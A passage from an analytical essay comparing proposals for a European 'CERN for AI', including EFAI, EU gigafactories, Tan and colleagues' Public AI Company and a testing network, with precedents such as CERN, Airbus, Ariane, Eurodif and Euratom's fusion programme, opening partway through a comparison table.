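| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | No single model | Partly | No known formula | France, whose champion Mistral stays outside | Euratom's research programme |
| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | CERN | Yes | Open research and model access instead of sites | National companies stay outside | JET, but much nearer the market |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | CERN, Airbus and others | Yes | Rights may depend on contributions | Depends on who joins | ESA's Ariane |
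| Tan and colleagues' Public AI Company | Airbus | Yes | No fixed quotas, but a member per country | National companies or laboratories would join | Airbus or Unidata |
| EU gigafactories | CERN | Yes | States pay for sites at home | Not relevant | ESA's optional programmes |
| Belfield's project led by the United States | No single model | Yes | Undecided | The United States, which would lead | Eurodif |
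| Network of government testing institutes | No single model | No | None | Britain and the United States | CERN's fusion study group |

Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a network of European AI laboratories, list six features that they think made CERN succeed. It has a treaty, takes only public money, and is independent of companies and single governments. Each member sends a scientific and a political delegate to the council. Funding is large and lasts for decades, the work is concentrated in one place, and visiting researchers take their knowledge home. Hoos and Irgens conclude that the Commission's research grants resemble CERN as little as its gigafactories do, and by these tests they are right.

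EFAI also does poorly on the list because it has no treaty of its own and depends mainly on company money. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have the single hub, but it would also take company money and sell licences. Its legal form is closer to that of JET, which was also a Joint Undertaking.

The list does not mention that CERN has no product to sell and does no military work, which may have mattered most. Hoos and Irgens want a CERN for AI to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, and their own organisation would be a natural candidate to shape it. But the CERN of the 1950s did not give its members an atomic industry, and some of them stopped it from taking up fusion, a more practical subject. CERN is a good precedent for a centre that studies how AI works and publishes everything, but a poor one for building a model to compete with American ones. Ariane is a better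 precedent for that. Governments paid for Ariane because they wanted a launcher that no foreign supplier could withhold, and they let one member lead.

The Airbus label suits Tan and colleagues' company better, since it too would sell one product under one brand and let members own their part of the business. But an aeroplane is easier to divide than a model. Workers in one country can finish a wing and ship it for assembly elsewhere, while training a base model is a single job. Members could take charge of data, testing or adaptation to their own languages, but whoever ran the training would hold something like France's position at Airbus, where it had the final assembly line, and more of the know-how. Airbus also began with two main partners, so Tan and colleagues' advice to start small is closer to the precedent than their long list of possible members.

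Belfield's American-led project would look most like Eurodif. One partner would own nearly all the technology, and the others would buy a right to some of the output. France's partners in Eurodif got their fuel but did not learn enough to build a plant of their own, and most advocates of European AI want to escape that position.

The testing network, which compares methods but inspects nobody, resembles the fusion study group that CERN hosted after 1958. Nau warned against mistaking such activity for integration. He wrote that he could easily have counted meetings, exchanged reports and visiting staff to show that Europe's nuclear scientists were closer than ever, but that he would have missed what kept their programmes apart. Still, the fusion group had more lasting effects than its results suggested. According to Curli, Euratom's observers included the Italian physicist Donato Palumbo,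 who then ran Euratom's fusion research for 28 years. The laboratory that Britain built on its own later became the site of the joint machine.
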